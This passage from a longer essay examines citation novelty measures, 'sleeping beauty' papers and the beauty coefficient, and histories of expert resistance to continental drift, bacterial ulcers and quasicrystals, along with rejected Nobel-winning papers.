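Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that most new combinations bring no citation advantage. Kedrick, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress*, mapped the concepts in 34 million papers as a network, joining two concepts when a paper first used both. If earlier papers have linked A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, a paper that links A to E turns this chain into a ring. The researchers call the unexplored connections across the ring a knowledge gap. Leonard Adleman closed such a ring in 1994 when he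 showed that DNA molecules could solve a mathematical problem about routes through a network.

Only 0.84% of papers opened a gap. These papers had 57% higher odds of reaching the top 1% by citations than papers with no new pair of concepts, and they received fewer citations over the first five years but more over twenty. More than a quarter of papers introduced a new pair without opening a gap. They were no more likely than papers with no new pair to reach the top 1%, and less likely to reach the top 5% or the top 20%.

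Other measures also give mixed results. *Triadic Novelty* reports that papers introducing new topics to a field gained citations within five years only if other researchers took up those topics. This finding is partly circular, because researchers who take up a topic tend to cite the paper that introduced it.

*Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025) distinguishes temporal novelty, or how active a paper's research frontier currently is, from spatial novelty, or how much the paper differs from its neighbours. Among papers with low spatial novelty, high temporal novelty made a paper 1.6 times as likely to reach the most cited quarter. High spatial novelty added only 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points. Economists seem to have rewarded papers much more for being current than for being different.

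*Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) used a language model to classify 15,322 *Nature Communications* papers. Papers with only new results received more citations than those with new theory, methods and results. But the model put more than 98% of papers into one of these two groups, so it may have missed finer differences.

### How to measure a long sleep

A paper has delayed recognition when it receives few citations for a long period and then many. In *Sleeping Beauties in science*, van Raan (2004) introduced the term "sleeping beauty" for a paper with extreme delayed recognition. He defined sleeping beauties by how long they sleep, how few citations they receive in that time, and how many they receive in the next four years. In his strictest category, "deep sleep", a paper averages at most one citation a year for five to ten years.

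These thresholds are arbitrary. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, proposed a "beauty coefficient" that does without them. It compares a paper's citations with a straight line drawn from its citations in the year of publication to those in its peak year:

B = sum, from publication to the peak year, of (line − citations) / (citations, or 1 if there were none).

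Suppose a paper receives 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 20 citations in its first six years.

| Years since publication | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Straight line | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Gap | 0 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 0 |
| Gap divided by citations (or by 1) | 0 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 0 |

The last row adds up to 39. A paper would score 0 if its citations rose steadily along the line or peaked in its year of publication. Early citations reduce the coefficient sharply. If the paper had received two citations in each of the four years before the peak, with none in the year of publication, it would score only 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16.

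### How rare are sleeping beauties?

How common delayed recognition is depends on how it is defined. Among about a million papers from 1988, van Raan found 48, or about 1 in 21,000, that were rarely cited for ten years and then received more than 20 citations in the next four. He estimated that doubling the number of citations required in those four years would reduce the number of these "sleeping beauties" by a factor of 2^6.6, or nearly 100.

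Later studies measured how often neglected papers gain recognition. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) identified 989,205 physics papers that had no citations for five years. Only 52 of them, or about 1 in 19,000, then averaged at least five citations a year for two years. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) put the chance of later recognition at about 1 in 1,000 for medical papers that had received few or no citations in their first five years. An author whose paper nobody has cited therefore has little reason to assume that it is ahead of its field and will be recognized later.

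Ke and colleagues calculated the beauty coefficient for 22 million papers and concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional. They found a continuous range of scores, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out that counting sleeping beauties with the coefficient still requires choosing a cut-off.

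A score of about 33 put a paper in the top 1%, so the example paper, which scored 39, would qualify after only five years. The top 1,000 papers, about 1 in 22,000, scored at least 318. Mild delays are therefore common and extreme ones rare, which is compatible with van Raan's results.

Chance alone does not produce the extreme cases. When Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled citations between physics papers while preserving the order of publication, no paper scored above 30, whereas one paper scored 1,722 in the real data.

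### What wakes a paper

Van Raan's most extreme case was a 1986 paper by the physicist Larry Romans on supergravity, a theory that combines gravity with a proposed symmetry between particles. The paper received no citations for ten years, then 64 in the next four. In 1995 Joseph Polchinski independently discovered the phenomenon Romans had described. One of Polchinski's colleagues remembered the earlier paper, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute, and Polchinski cited it. Van Raan, who corresponded with both physicists, concluded that the whole field had been dormant in 1986 and that string theorists were more ready for the idea by 1995.

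Wayne Zachary's 1977 paper gained recognition for a different reason, as a source of test data. Zachary, an anthropologist, had recorded the friendships in a karate club that split in two after a dispute. The paper attracted little attention for decades. Then Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman used its data to test a method for finding communities within networks, and others began testing their own methods on the same data.

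Papers that gain recognition late, known as sleeping beauties, often gain it from other fields. Ke and colleagues found that about 80% of the top 1,000 sleeping beauties received at least three-quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. Practical applications can also bring a paper recognition. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, reports van Raan's finding that 16% of sleeping beauties in physics gained recognition when patents cited them.

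### Neglect is not rejection

Neither Romans nor Zachary seems to have faced experts who studied the work and dismissed it. Scientists had no use for their papers until the field changed or a new method required the data. By contrast, leading scientists heard Polanyi's theory and told him it was wrong. Both neglect and rejection delay recognition, but they call for different remedies. A journal had already published Romans's paper, so more lenient reviewers would not have helped, but better tools for finding old papers might have.

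The beauty coefficient can't distinguish neglect from rejection, and it can be high when neither occurred. The eleventh-highest score in Ke and colleagues' data belongs to a 1916 paper by Irving Langmuir, whose awakening they date to 2003. But Langmuir's theory of adsorption quickly prevailed over Polanyi's rival theory, and he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1932. Scientists often use a well-known result without citing the original paper, and they now publish far more papers that could cite it. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that comparing papers of different ages can be misleading.

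Delayed recognition can affect research on delayed recognition. Eugene Garfield, a founder of citation analysis, wrote a paper on the subject in 1980. *Forsaking your own* (2025) reports that his paper received only 10 citations up to 2004, the year van Raan's study appeared, and then 20 in the four years to 2010. Garfield was already eminent in the field, so low status can't explain the neglect.

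Van Raan told Pesquisa FAPESP that the great majority of neglected papers will stay unnoticed "simply because they are not interesting". Historians need referee reports, published attacks or records of refused funding to show that experts rejected a paper. A low citation count is not enough, and a rejected idea may have a high count if many critics cite it to argue against it.

### Citations do not measure correctness

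Researchers cite papers for their methods, data or background as well as for their conclusions. Network scientists who cite Zachary mostly want his data and don't need to decide whether he was right about why the karate club split. Some researchers cite a claim to dispute it. Results that fail to replicate can keep attracting citations, while a correct result may attract none if nobody needs it.

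High citation counts are weak evidence that an unconventional claim is true. In the base-rate example, 135 unconventional claims pass review, of which 40 are correct and 95 are wrong. If correct claims are twice as likely as wrong ones to become highly cited, at 20% compared with 10%, about 8 correct claims and 9 or 10 wrong ones will be highly cited. More than half of the highly cited claims will therefore be wrong.

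Studies of funding and publication decisions that check reviewers' judgments against later citations measure only how well reviewers predicted influence. To find out how often experts reject correct ideas, researchers need cases in which later evidence settled who was right.

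## Three correct ideas that experts resisted: continental drift, bacterial ulcers and quasicrystals

Experts resisted continental drift, the bacterial cause of stomach ulcers, and quasicrystals, and later evidence showed that all three ideas were correct. Three famous successes can't show how often experts reject correct claims, but they do show what the experts objected to, which objections were sound, and what changed their minds. Popular accounts get several of these points wrong.

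### Wegener's case for continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since drifted apart. He set out the evidence in a book, *The Origin of Continents and Oceans*, first published in 1915 and in English in 1924.

The coasts of South America and Africa fit together, and some rock formations that end at one shore continue on the other. Fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small reptile that could hardly have swum across an ocean, turn up in both Brazil and southern Africa. Ancient glaciers left debris in India and southern Africa, while coal, which forms from lush vegetation, lies under the Arctic island of Spitsbergen.

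Many geologists explained the shared fossils by land bridges that had since sunk beneath the sea. Wegener pointed out that continents consist of lighter rock than the ocean floor and float on denser rock below, so a land bridge could no more sink than an iceberg could.

Other parts of Wegener's case were wrong. He suggested that the Earth's rotation pushes continents towards the equator and that tidal forces drag them westwards. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that these forces were far too weak to move a continent through solid rock. Wegener also relied on measurements that seemed to show Greenland moving away from Europe by more than 10 metres a year, but the North Atlantic widens by only about 2 centimetres a year.

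Jeffreys went on to conclude that drift was physically impossible. That does not follow, because some other force might be strong enough. In the late 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed one. He thought heat from radioactive decay keeps the rock beneath the crust slowly circulating, and that this movement carries the continents. His idea is close to the modern view, but nobody could test it at the time and it changed few minds.

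In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), the historian Naomi Oreskes disputes the common explanation that geologists rejected drift because Wegener had no plausible mechanism. Geologists had accepted ice ages before anyone could explain them, and drift remained unpopular in the United States after Holmes supplied a mechanism. Opinion elsewhere was more divided, and the South African geologist Alexander du Toit spent years collecting evidence for drift.

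Oreskes argues that American geologists objected to Wegener's method as well as his conclusion. They thought a scientist should gather facts and weigh several hypotheses, whereas Wegener seemed to have chosen his answer first and then looked for support. Drift also conflicted with the American account of how the crust floats, which government surveyors had used with great success. If Oreskes is right, weak evidence can't fully explain the rejection, because geologists in other countries had the same evidence and were more open to drift.

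### Magnetic stripes and Morley's rejected paper

The question reopened in the 1950s through the study of magnetism in rocks, some of which record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as they form. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley took part in this work and published two accounts of it, the fuller one in *The Zebra Pattern*. In 1957 Philip Dubois compared the ancient positions of the magnetic pole recorded in European and North American rocks. The two sets differed by about as much as they should if the continents had moved apart, but uncertainty about the older poles left many researchers unconvinced.

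In one survey of the literature, 141 of 277 rocks recorded a magnetic field opposite to today's. Some researchers concluded that the Earth's field reverses from time to time. Others thought that certain mixtures of minerals reverse their own magnetism as they cool. According to Morley, the argument lasted about 15 years.

In 1961 Arthur Raff and Ronald Mason published a magnetic map of the north-eastern Pacific floor. It showed parallel stripes of stronger and weaker magnetism, hundreds of kilometres long, which they admitted they could not explain. In the same year Robert Dietz published a theory that Harry Hess had worked out independently. In their theory, hot rock rises at mid-ocean ridges, spreads outwards as new sea floor, and eventually sinks back into the Earth.

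Morley saw that the theory would explain the stripes. Rock that cools at a ridge records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field at the time and then moves away. When the field reverses, the next strip of rock records the opposite direction. He used the stripes to estimate the speed of the sea floor. A pair of stripes, one for each direction, was about 35 kilometres wide. If the field reverses every half a million years, a pair takes a million years to form, so the sea floor moves 3.5 centimetres a year.

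Morley sent a short paper to *Nature* in February 1963, and the journal rejected it two months later, saying it had no room. In April he tried the *Journal of Geophysical Research*, which rejected it in late August and enclosed a note from an anonymous referee. In *The Zebra Pattern*, Morley quotes the referee as writing that the idea was interesting but "most appropriate over martinis". His earlier account, *Early Work Leading to the Explanation of the Banded Geomagnetic Imprinting* (1986), gives the setting as a cocktail party. *Seafloor Spreading (1963)*, a Canadian government page from ISED, says both journals found the idea too speculative, but in Morley's own accounts only the second gave a reason of that kind.

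On 7 September 1963 *Nature* published a paper by Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews that gave the same explanation. Morley blamed his rejections on referees with a stake in the debate. He offers little evidence for this, since he did not know who the referee was and *Nature* accepted the idea from Vine and Matthews within months of rejecting his version. They also had a new magnetic survey of a ridge in the Indian Ocean, which Morley lacked. *Nature* may have decided differently because of that survey, or just by chance.

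The referee had some reason to find the paper far-fetched, because it combined three unproven theories: drift, sea-floor spreading and magnetic reversals. If he gave each an even chance and thought they were unrelated, the probability that all three were true would be 1/8, or odds of 1 to 7. But Morley argued that together they explained the stripes, which nobody could explain otherwise. If the stripes were 20 times as likely with all three theories true as otherwise, the odds would become 20 to 7, or a probability of 0.74. A referee who only counted the paper's assumptions would have missed this. Morley also proposed testing the idea by dating rocks at widely spaced points on the sea floor and counting the reversals between them.

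Few people knew enough to judge the argument. Morley presented it to about 40 geologists and geophysicists in Quebec in June 1963, and nobody asked a question. He later thought that they knew too little about either sea-floor spreading or rock magnetism, and that he had explained it too briefly. Intellectual distance seems to have made this audience indifferent, although it made reviewers more generous in the medical-school experiment.

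Vine told Morley that his own paper had also met a cool reception at first. Opinion shifted in 1965 and 1966. By then researchers had used lava on land to date the most recent reversals, and they found the same sequence in the stripes on the sea floor. A survey by the research ship *Eltanin* showed that the stripes on one side of a ridge in the South Pacific were almost a mirror image of those on the other, as expected if the sea floor was spreading. By the end of the decade, most Earth scientists had accepted that continents move, more than 50 years after Wegener proposed it but only a few years after Vine and Matthews explained the stripes.

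The theory that experts accepted, plate tectonics, is somewhat different from Wegener's. It holds that continents ride on large plates that usually also include ocean floor, rather than pushing through it as he supposed.

### How medicine lost the bacterial theory of ulcers

Peptic ulcers are sores in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. Most result from infection with a bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori*. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall shared a Nobel Prize in 2005 for this discovery, but the general idea that bacteria cause ulcers was by then more than a century old.

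Šešelja and Straßer's *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* summarises the standard history, in which researchers studied acid and bacteria as rival causes of ulcers until 1954. That year the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people, and the field gave up on the bacterial theory. Palmer had used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly.

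In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman used this history to illustrate a model of how sharing results can mislead a scientific community. Scientists in the model repeatedly choose between two methods, such as reducing acid and killing bacteria, without knowing how often each one works. A scientist's opinion of a method consists of two numbers, α and β, which act like successes and failures she has already seen. She expects the method to work with probability

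α / (α + β),

and after s successes in n new attempts this becomes

(α + s) / (α + β + n).

She always uses the method that currently looks better, and she learns from her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to.

Suppose she starts with α = 3 and β = 1 for reducing acid, so she expects it to work 75% of the time, and with α = 1 and β = 3 for killing bacteria, so she expects that to work 25% of the time. If the true rates are 75% and 80%, she will keep reducing acid, get roughly the results she expected, and probably never discover that killing bacteria works better.

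A community can avoid this mistake if some of its members keep trying the other method. Zollman compared two kinds of group. In one, everyone saw all the results, and in the other, scientists were arranged in a ring and each saw only her own results and those of two neighbours. The ring was more likely to settle on the better method. When everyone sees all the results, a run of bad luck with the better method can lead the whole group to drop it, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the error.

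Stubbornness also helped. When Zollman gave the scientists very large values of α and β, so that new results hardly changed their beliefs, the fully connected groups did better than the ring. Stubborn scientists who saw few results often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a community needs a variety of approaches, but only temporarily.

The two methods in Zollman's main simulations worked 50% and 49.9% of the time, so they were extremely hard to tell apart. Sarita Rosenstock, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner found in 2017 that limiting communication helps only when the learning problem is this difficult. Antibiotics were far better than acid reduction at keeping ulcers from returning, so the model may apply poorly to ulcer research, the case Zollman chose.

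The history itself may also be wrong, because Palmer's study can't have led researchers to abandon the bacterial theory if they had already done so. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before Palmer's study. Only 4 of the 162 papers they analysed mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail, while 145 contained the letters "acid".

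Radomski and colleagues point to several earlier causes of the resistance. In the 1900s and 1910s, Fenton Turck and Edward Rosenow each blamed a different bacterium, both wrongly, and other researchers could not reproduce their results. Rosenow also thought the infection began in places such as the teeth and tonsils, and recommended surgically removing the infected tissue. Cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion did relieve ulcers, and the rise in ulcers among soldiers in the Second World War drew attention to stress. Many researchers already thought ulcers had several causes, so they were not simply choosing between acid and bacteria.

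They also doubt that a widely read error would go unchallenged, since more readers means more potential critics. Readers could have challenged Palmer with work from 1940 that Palmer cited. In it, Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and warned that the kind of stain Palmer later used was unsuitable.

The search covers only English-language papers in one database from 1943 onward, so it can't show when the theory lost its support. A generation earlier, failures to reproduce Turck's and Rosenow's results may have discouraged others from looking for the right bacterium, in something like Zollman's process. But nobody has shown that, and Radomski and colleagues say that other historical examples of the process may be hard to find. The model shows only that sharing results could make a field abandon a good idea.

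### Marshall and Warren's evidence

Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, first noticed curved bacteria in an inflamed stomach lining in 1979. He and Marshall, a young doctor, then examined 100 patients having an endoscopy. In their 1984 paper in *The Lancet*, they reported bacteria in 58 of them, including all 13 with a duodenal ulcer, and proposed that the bacteria might be an important cause of ulcers.

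The Gastroenterological Society of Australia turned down Marshall's abstract for its 1983 meeting. A University of Washington lecture gives the meeting's acceptance rate as 90%, but according to the rejection letter, which Marshall later made public, the society accepted 56 of 67 abstracts, or 84%. Either way, the organisers ranked an abstract on a Nobel-winning discovery near the bottom. The rejection delayed Warren and Marshall only a little, because *The Lancet* published their letters the same year and a workshop of specialists in related bacteria put Marshall on its programme.

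Gastroenterologists generally believed that excess acid caused ulcers and that nothing could live in the stomach. The second belief was wrong. As Good Morning America explains, the bacterium surrounds itself with ammonia, which neutralises the acid. Gastroenterologists had better reasons to doubt that it caused ulcers, because many infected patients had no ulcer and the bacteria might have colonised tissue already damaged. Several earlier researchers had found stomach bacteria and interpreted them this way. Drugs that reduced acid also healed ulcers, at least until patients stopped taking them.

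Marshall's manner may have added to the resistance. Walter Peterson, one of the sceptics, told Good Morning America that Marshall had seemed like a zealot. Marshall in turn called Peterson and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia".

In July 1984, by the Lasker Foundation's account, Marshall drank a broth full of the bacteria. According to the report he and his colleagues published in 1985, he had gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, on the tenth day, and it had largely cleared up by the fourteenth. He never developed an ulcer, so the experiment can't have proved that antibiotics cure ulcers, although the AMNH museum article *The Bacteria and "The Guinea Pig Doctor"* presents it as proof. It did show that the bacteria could infect and inflame a healthy stomach, which answered the objection that they merely colonise damaged tissue. But the only subject was Marshall himself, who was not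 impartial.

To show that the bacteria cause ulcers, researchers had to kill them and see whether the ulcers stayed away. In 1988 Marshall and his colleagues reported a double-blind trial in 100 patients with duodenal ulcers. Over the following year, ulcers returned in 21% of the healed patients whose infection had cleared and in 84% of those whose infection persisted. These two groups were not fully randomised, so they may have differed in other ways. The infection also cleared mainly in patients who took bismuth, which might have protected the stomach in some other way.

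An Austrian trial in 1993 avoided both problems. Erich Hentschel and his colleagues gave all 104 patients the same acid-reducing drug and randomly assigned half to receive antibiotics as well and half a placebo. Ulcers returned within a year in 8% of the antibiotic group and 86% of the placebo group. In February 1994 an NIH consensus panel recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients infected with *H. pylori*.

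The physician Kimball Atwood argued in *Skeptical Inquirer* in 2004 that the story of a persecuted genius is a myth. In his view, researchers took the hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers seriously from early on and accepted it about as quickly as the evidence allowed. The dates mostly support him. Only 11 years passed between the first letters in *The Lancet* and the NIH recommendation, and each trial had to recruit patients, treat them and follow them for a year. An enthusiastic doctor could have begun prescribing antibiotics after the 1988 trial, but those who wanted a properly randomised comparison had to wait only five more years.

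Most of the harm from the experts' error fell on earlier patients. Freedberg and Barron saw the bacteria in 1940, 43 years before those letters. According to the University of Washington lecture, the authorities fined John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, for treating ulcers with antibiotics. As far as is known, he did not run a controlled trial, and without one his colleagues couldn't tell his treatment from the many that patients believe in but that don't work.

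### Shechtman's forbidden crystal

On 8 April 1982 the Israeli materials scientist Dan Shechtman passed a beam of electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese at the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST). The atoms scattered the beam into a pattern of sharp spots, as a crystal would. But the spots formed rings of ten, which, according to textbooks, no crystal could produce.

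Textbooks had a proof that limited the rotational symmetries of crystals, which scientists then defined as arrangements of atoms that repeat at regular intervals. If a crystal looks the same after a turn through an angle θ, then turning the shortest step between two identical points by θ in either direction also leads to an identical point. Adding the two turned steps gives a step along the original line that is 2 cos θ times as long. Because the pattern repeats, 2 cos θ must be a whole number.

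| Symmetry | Angle θ | 2 cos θ | Possible in a repeating crystal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 180° | −2 | Yes |
| Threefold | 120° | −1 | Yes |
| Fourfold | 90° | 0 | Yes |
| Fivefold | 72° | 0.618 | No |
| Sixfold | 60° | 1 | Yes |
| Tenfold | 36° | 1.618 | No |

The proof is correct, but it applies only to patterns that repeat. Crystallographers had wrongly assumed that only repeating patterns could produce sharp spots.

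The obvious explanation for Shechtman's pattern was twinning, in which several ordinary crystals grow together at different angles. Five or ten crystals arranged like slices of a pie can produce a pattern that looks tenfold. Shechtman tested for this the same day. Slides by Shechtman (2018) show four images, each made from the electrons in a different part of the pattern. Twinned crystals would have lit up different areas, but the same area lit up in all four. He also narrowed the electron beam to about 40 nanometres and still got the whole pattern, so any twins had to be smaller still. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry honors the discovery of quasicrystals* (2011) gives the beam width as 20 nanometres.

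### Why publication took two years

Shechtman's results did not appear until November 1984, but he and his colleague Ilan Blech first submitted a paper only that summer, so repeated journal rejections do not explain the two-year delay, according to the chemist Hargittai (2024) in *Tribute to the support groups in the quasicrystal discovery*. Shechtman had no model to explain his observation, and John Cahn, the senior scientist who had invited him to the bureau, dismissed it as twinning. Cahn read the paper at about the time it was submitted, and the experiments convinced him. Cahn later said that he had not seen the data in 1982, and that if he had, they would not have wasted two years.

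The *Journal of Applied Physics* rejected the paper that September. Shechtman later told the American Physical Society that the editor had not sent it out for review, but the editor's letter, which Hargittai quotes, mentions a reviewer. The editor wrote that the paper would not reach the right audience through his journal and that the decision was "not a comment on the technical quality of your work".

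This reason is plausible, although editors sometimes give such reasons to be polite. The paper was a long report on many aluminium–manganese alloys, and Cahn complained that it buried the new one in half a paragraph. He suspected that the authors had done this to slip it past the referee. If so, they weakened their paper because they expected a novelty penalty, and the journal then rejected it for being about metallurgy. A metallurgical journal published it in 1985.

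Cahn, Shechtman, Blech and the French theorist Denis Gratias wrote a much shorter paper about the new alloy alone. Its hardest review was inside the bureau, whose editorial board had to approve every paper. The board had been embarrassed by earlier papers on polywater, a supposed new form of water that turned out to be contaminated ordinary water. It consulted crystallographers, who argued that fivefold symmetry was impossible, but it approved the paper in mid-October after many meetings. *Physical Review Letters* published the paper about three weeks after receiving it.

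The board's caution was sensible because its members knew of a recent, very similar claim that was false, and the delay was only a few months. Science may have lost more from researchers who never submitted their findings. NIST's *The Nobel Moment* mentions at least one other scientist who had seen similar patterns and set them aside to continue with more conventional research.

### Pauling's explanation and its tests

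Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, was the most famous opponent of quasicrystals. He accepted Shechtman's measurements of the alloy but argued that it consisted of twinned cubic crystals. In his model, each crystal had an unusually large repeating unit of about a thousand atoms, arranged in clusters with nearly fivefold symmetry.

This was a reasonable position in 1985. The crystals were too small for X-ray diffraction, which is more precise than electron diffraction, and rapid cooling had left defects that blurred the spots. Shechtman and Blech's own model was wrong too. They thought clusters of atoms had joined at random but all faced the same way, which would have made the material a kind of glass.

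Paul Steinhardt and Dov Levine, at the University of Pennsylvania, had a better explanation. The mathematician Roger Penrose had shown in the 1970s that two kinds of tile can cover a surface in an orderly pattern that never repeats. Steinhardt and Levine worked out a three-dimensional version and calculated that it would produce sharp spots with the forbidden symmetry. Their calculated pattern was nearly identical to Shechtman's. They published it six weeks after his paper and called the structure a "quasicrystal".

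Researchers could distinguish between these explanations once they had better crystals. In 1987 An-Pang Tsai and colleagues in Japan discovered an alloy of aluminium, copper and iron that forms quasicrystals even when it cools slowly, so they could grow large and nearly perfect ones. X-ray diffraction from these crystals produced much sharper spots. Pauling's model could match this pattern only if each repeating block contained hundreds of thousands of atoms, rather than a thousand. The International Union of Crystallography, which had refused to change its definition of a crystal on the basis of electron diffraction alone, then set up a committee. In 1991 the committee proposed a definition based on the diffraction spots a material produces rather than whether its atoms repeat.

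Physics Today reports that most crystallographers initially shared Pauling's suspicion, though not necessarily his explanation. According to NIST, he was the only prominent opponent left by about 1991. He still held his view in 1993, the year before he died.

Pauling did little to stop the research. Americans or scientists working in America made several of the main advances. Steinhardt and Levine were in Pennsylvania, and Leonid Bendersky discovered a second type of quasicrystal at the National Bureau of Standards. Pauling may have put off some chemists, and a radio report from KIOS (2011) claims that the United States was about the only place where the subject wasn't popular, because he discouraged people from studying it. Ron Lifshitz, a physicist who studies quasicrystals, told NIST that Pauling's opposition was good for science.

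### Why drift took so much longer

| | Continental drift | Bacterial ulcers | Quasicrystals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published | 1912 | 1983 | 1984 |
| Decisive evidence | Magnetic stripes, 1963–66 | Treatment trials, 1988–93 | X-ray diffraction, from 1987 |
| Wide or official acceptance | Late 1960s | 1994 | 1991 |
| Years from publication to acceptance | More than 50 | 11 | 7 |

The dates for ulcers start with Marshall and Warren. If they started with Freedberg and Barron's 1940 report, acceptance would have taken 54 years, about as long as it took for continental drift.

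The differences depend largely on how easily other scientists could check each claim. Many laboratories could make Shechtman's alloy and examine it with an electron microscope, so sceptics could see the ten spots themselves. Any hospital that did endoscopies could look for Marshall and Warren's bacteria, although testing whether antibiotics prevented ulcers took a year or more. No geologist in 1912 could measure a movement of 2 centimetres a year or map the magnetism of an ocean floor. Morley considered the airborne magnetometer essential to the discovery of plate tectonics. Engineers had developed it for other purposes, including detecting submarines, and researchers later adapted it for towing behind a ship.

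The lack of a mechanism mattered less than people often suppose. Holmes proposed a good mechanism for continental drift, but it persuaded few geologists. When geologists later accepted plate tectonics, they still disagreed about what drives the plates. The NIH panel recommended antibiotics for ulcers before anyone fully understood how *H. pylori* causes them. Steinhardt and Levine's theory helped the case for quasicrystals, partly because it turned a strange observation into a precise prediction, but many crystallographers still waited for X-ray evidence.

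Popular histories also give too much weight to individual opponents. Palmer published his study after most researchers had already lost interest in bacteria, and the study of quasicrystals grew rapidly while Pauling was attacking it. Jeffreys may have had more influence, and Morley wondered whether senior scientists were still deferring to him 40 years later. An authority's opinion probably has the most influence when nobody can do an experiment that would contradict it, as with drift before the 1950s.

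None of the key observations came from a project that a grant panel had approved to test an unorthodox idea. Warren noticed the bacteria while examining biopsies as part of his job. Shechtman, who was free to choose his own projects, was making alloys with so much manganese that they were too brittle to be useful. Raff and Mason produced the map that revived drift without being able to explain the stripes. This freedom may have mattered because, under Gross and Bergstrom's model, reviewers who were nearly sure that drift was wrong would have seen little value in paying to test it.

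## Rejected classics, failed claims and the missing base rate

Longer lists of rejected classics reveal more about reviewers' objections than the histories of continental drift, ulcers and quasicrystals do, but these lists also include only ideas that succeeded.

### Nobel-winning work that journals turned down

For *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries*, Campanario (2009) searched the autobiographies, Nobel lectures and interviews of winners of the science prizes. He found 19 laureates whose discoveries met with scepticism and 24 whose papers had trouble with editors or referees. The 24 account for only 21 cases because some of them shared a paper. The table groups these cases by the main objection.

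| Main objection | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts about the claim, its wording or the evidence | 8 | Superfluid helium-3, RNA that acts as an enzyme |
| Lack of interest, originality, suitability or space | 7 | Scanning tunnelling microscope, a standard method for copying DNA |
| No reason given | 6 | The double heterostructure laser |

Some cases in the first row look like the resistance that critics of peer review describe. A referee for *Physical Review Letters* insisted that helium-3 "cannot do what the authors are suggesting it does". Three referees for *Nature* criticised Thomas Cech for describing RNA in terms reserved for enzymes, which biochemists believed were always proteins.

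The second row contains a different kind of mistake. The *Journal of Chemical Physics* twice rejected Richard Ernst's paper on a faster way to record magnetic resonance spectra for not being original enough. If the editors didn't see what was new in the paper, they can't have penalized it for novelty. *Physical Review Letters* rejected a proposal by John Polanyi, Michael Polanyi's son, for a new class of lasers for lacking scientific interest, and another journal then published the same text.

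The collection also includes decisions by grant panels. In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked NIH for money to test whether he could alter a chosen gene in mammalian cells. The reviewers refused because they thought the DNA he introduced had almost no chance of finding its matching sequence. He went ahead anyway, and by 1984 he had good evidence that the method worked. When he applied again, the same committee began its review with "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice."

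Some rejections had good reasons. A referee found errors in Robert Laughlin's first theory of the fractional quantum Hall effect, an odd behaviour of electrons in strong magnetic fields. A journal turned down Macfarlane Burnet's work on antibodies for lack of experimental support, and he collected more data before publishing it elsewhere. Campanario accepts that objections like these were justified, although he believes that most of his cases show real resistance to discovery.

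In 2007 Campanario and E. Acedo also surveyed 815 authors of highly cited papers. According to an abstract quoted by PLOS, 132 replied, and 47 of them reported no problems with referees, editors or other scientists. The other 85, or 64% of those who replied, did have problems. The share among all 815 could be anywhere from 10%, if none of those who didn't reply had problems, to 94%, if all of them did. Authors with a grievance were probably more likely to reply.

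### What the evidence shows about Krebs and Fermi

Hans Krebs is a standard example of a rejected genius. In June 1937 *Nature* declined his first report of the citric acid cycle, the series of reactions through which cells extract energy from food. Campanario reprints the rejection letter, which contains no criticism of the science. The editor had enough submissions to fill the available space for seven or eight weeks and offered to keep Krebs's until the backlog cleared. Krebs instead sent the report to *Enzymologia*, which published it within two months. He later called the episode a "rejection or semi-rejection". In 1988 an anonymous writer in *Nature* described the rejection as a mistake, but it is not evidence of how experts judged the idea.

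The evidence on Enrico Fermi is weaker. In the usual story, *Nature* rejected his theory of beta decay, a form of radioactivity, in 1933 because it was too remote from reality. The Inquirer's *Not so fast* includes Fermi in a list of laureates whose findings were rejected, but offers no evidence. The story appears in the 1970 biography by his colleague Emilio Segrè, but a later biographer, David Schwartz, considers it unproven. Campanario's list of laureates whose papers were rejected does not include Fermi.

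The Inquirer has better evidence for Peter Ratcliffe, who shared the 2019 Nobel Prize in medicine for discovering how cells sense oxygen. It quotes the 1992 letter in which *Nature*'s editors rejected his paper, suggesting that it "would be better placed in a more specialized journal". As with Krebs, the editors had more papers than space, but they also misjudged how many readers would be interested.

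### Rejected economists

Gans and Shepherd (1994), in *How Are the Mighty Fallen*, asked more than 140 leading economists to describe papers that journals had rejected. They wrote to every living winner of the Nobel Prize and of the John Bates Clark Medal, a prize for younger American economists. More than 60% replied. A few said no journal had ever rejected their work, but most had received rejections, often many. Their article also covers papers that John Maynard Keynes rejected as editor of the *Economic Journal*.

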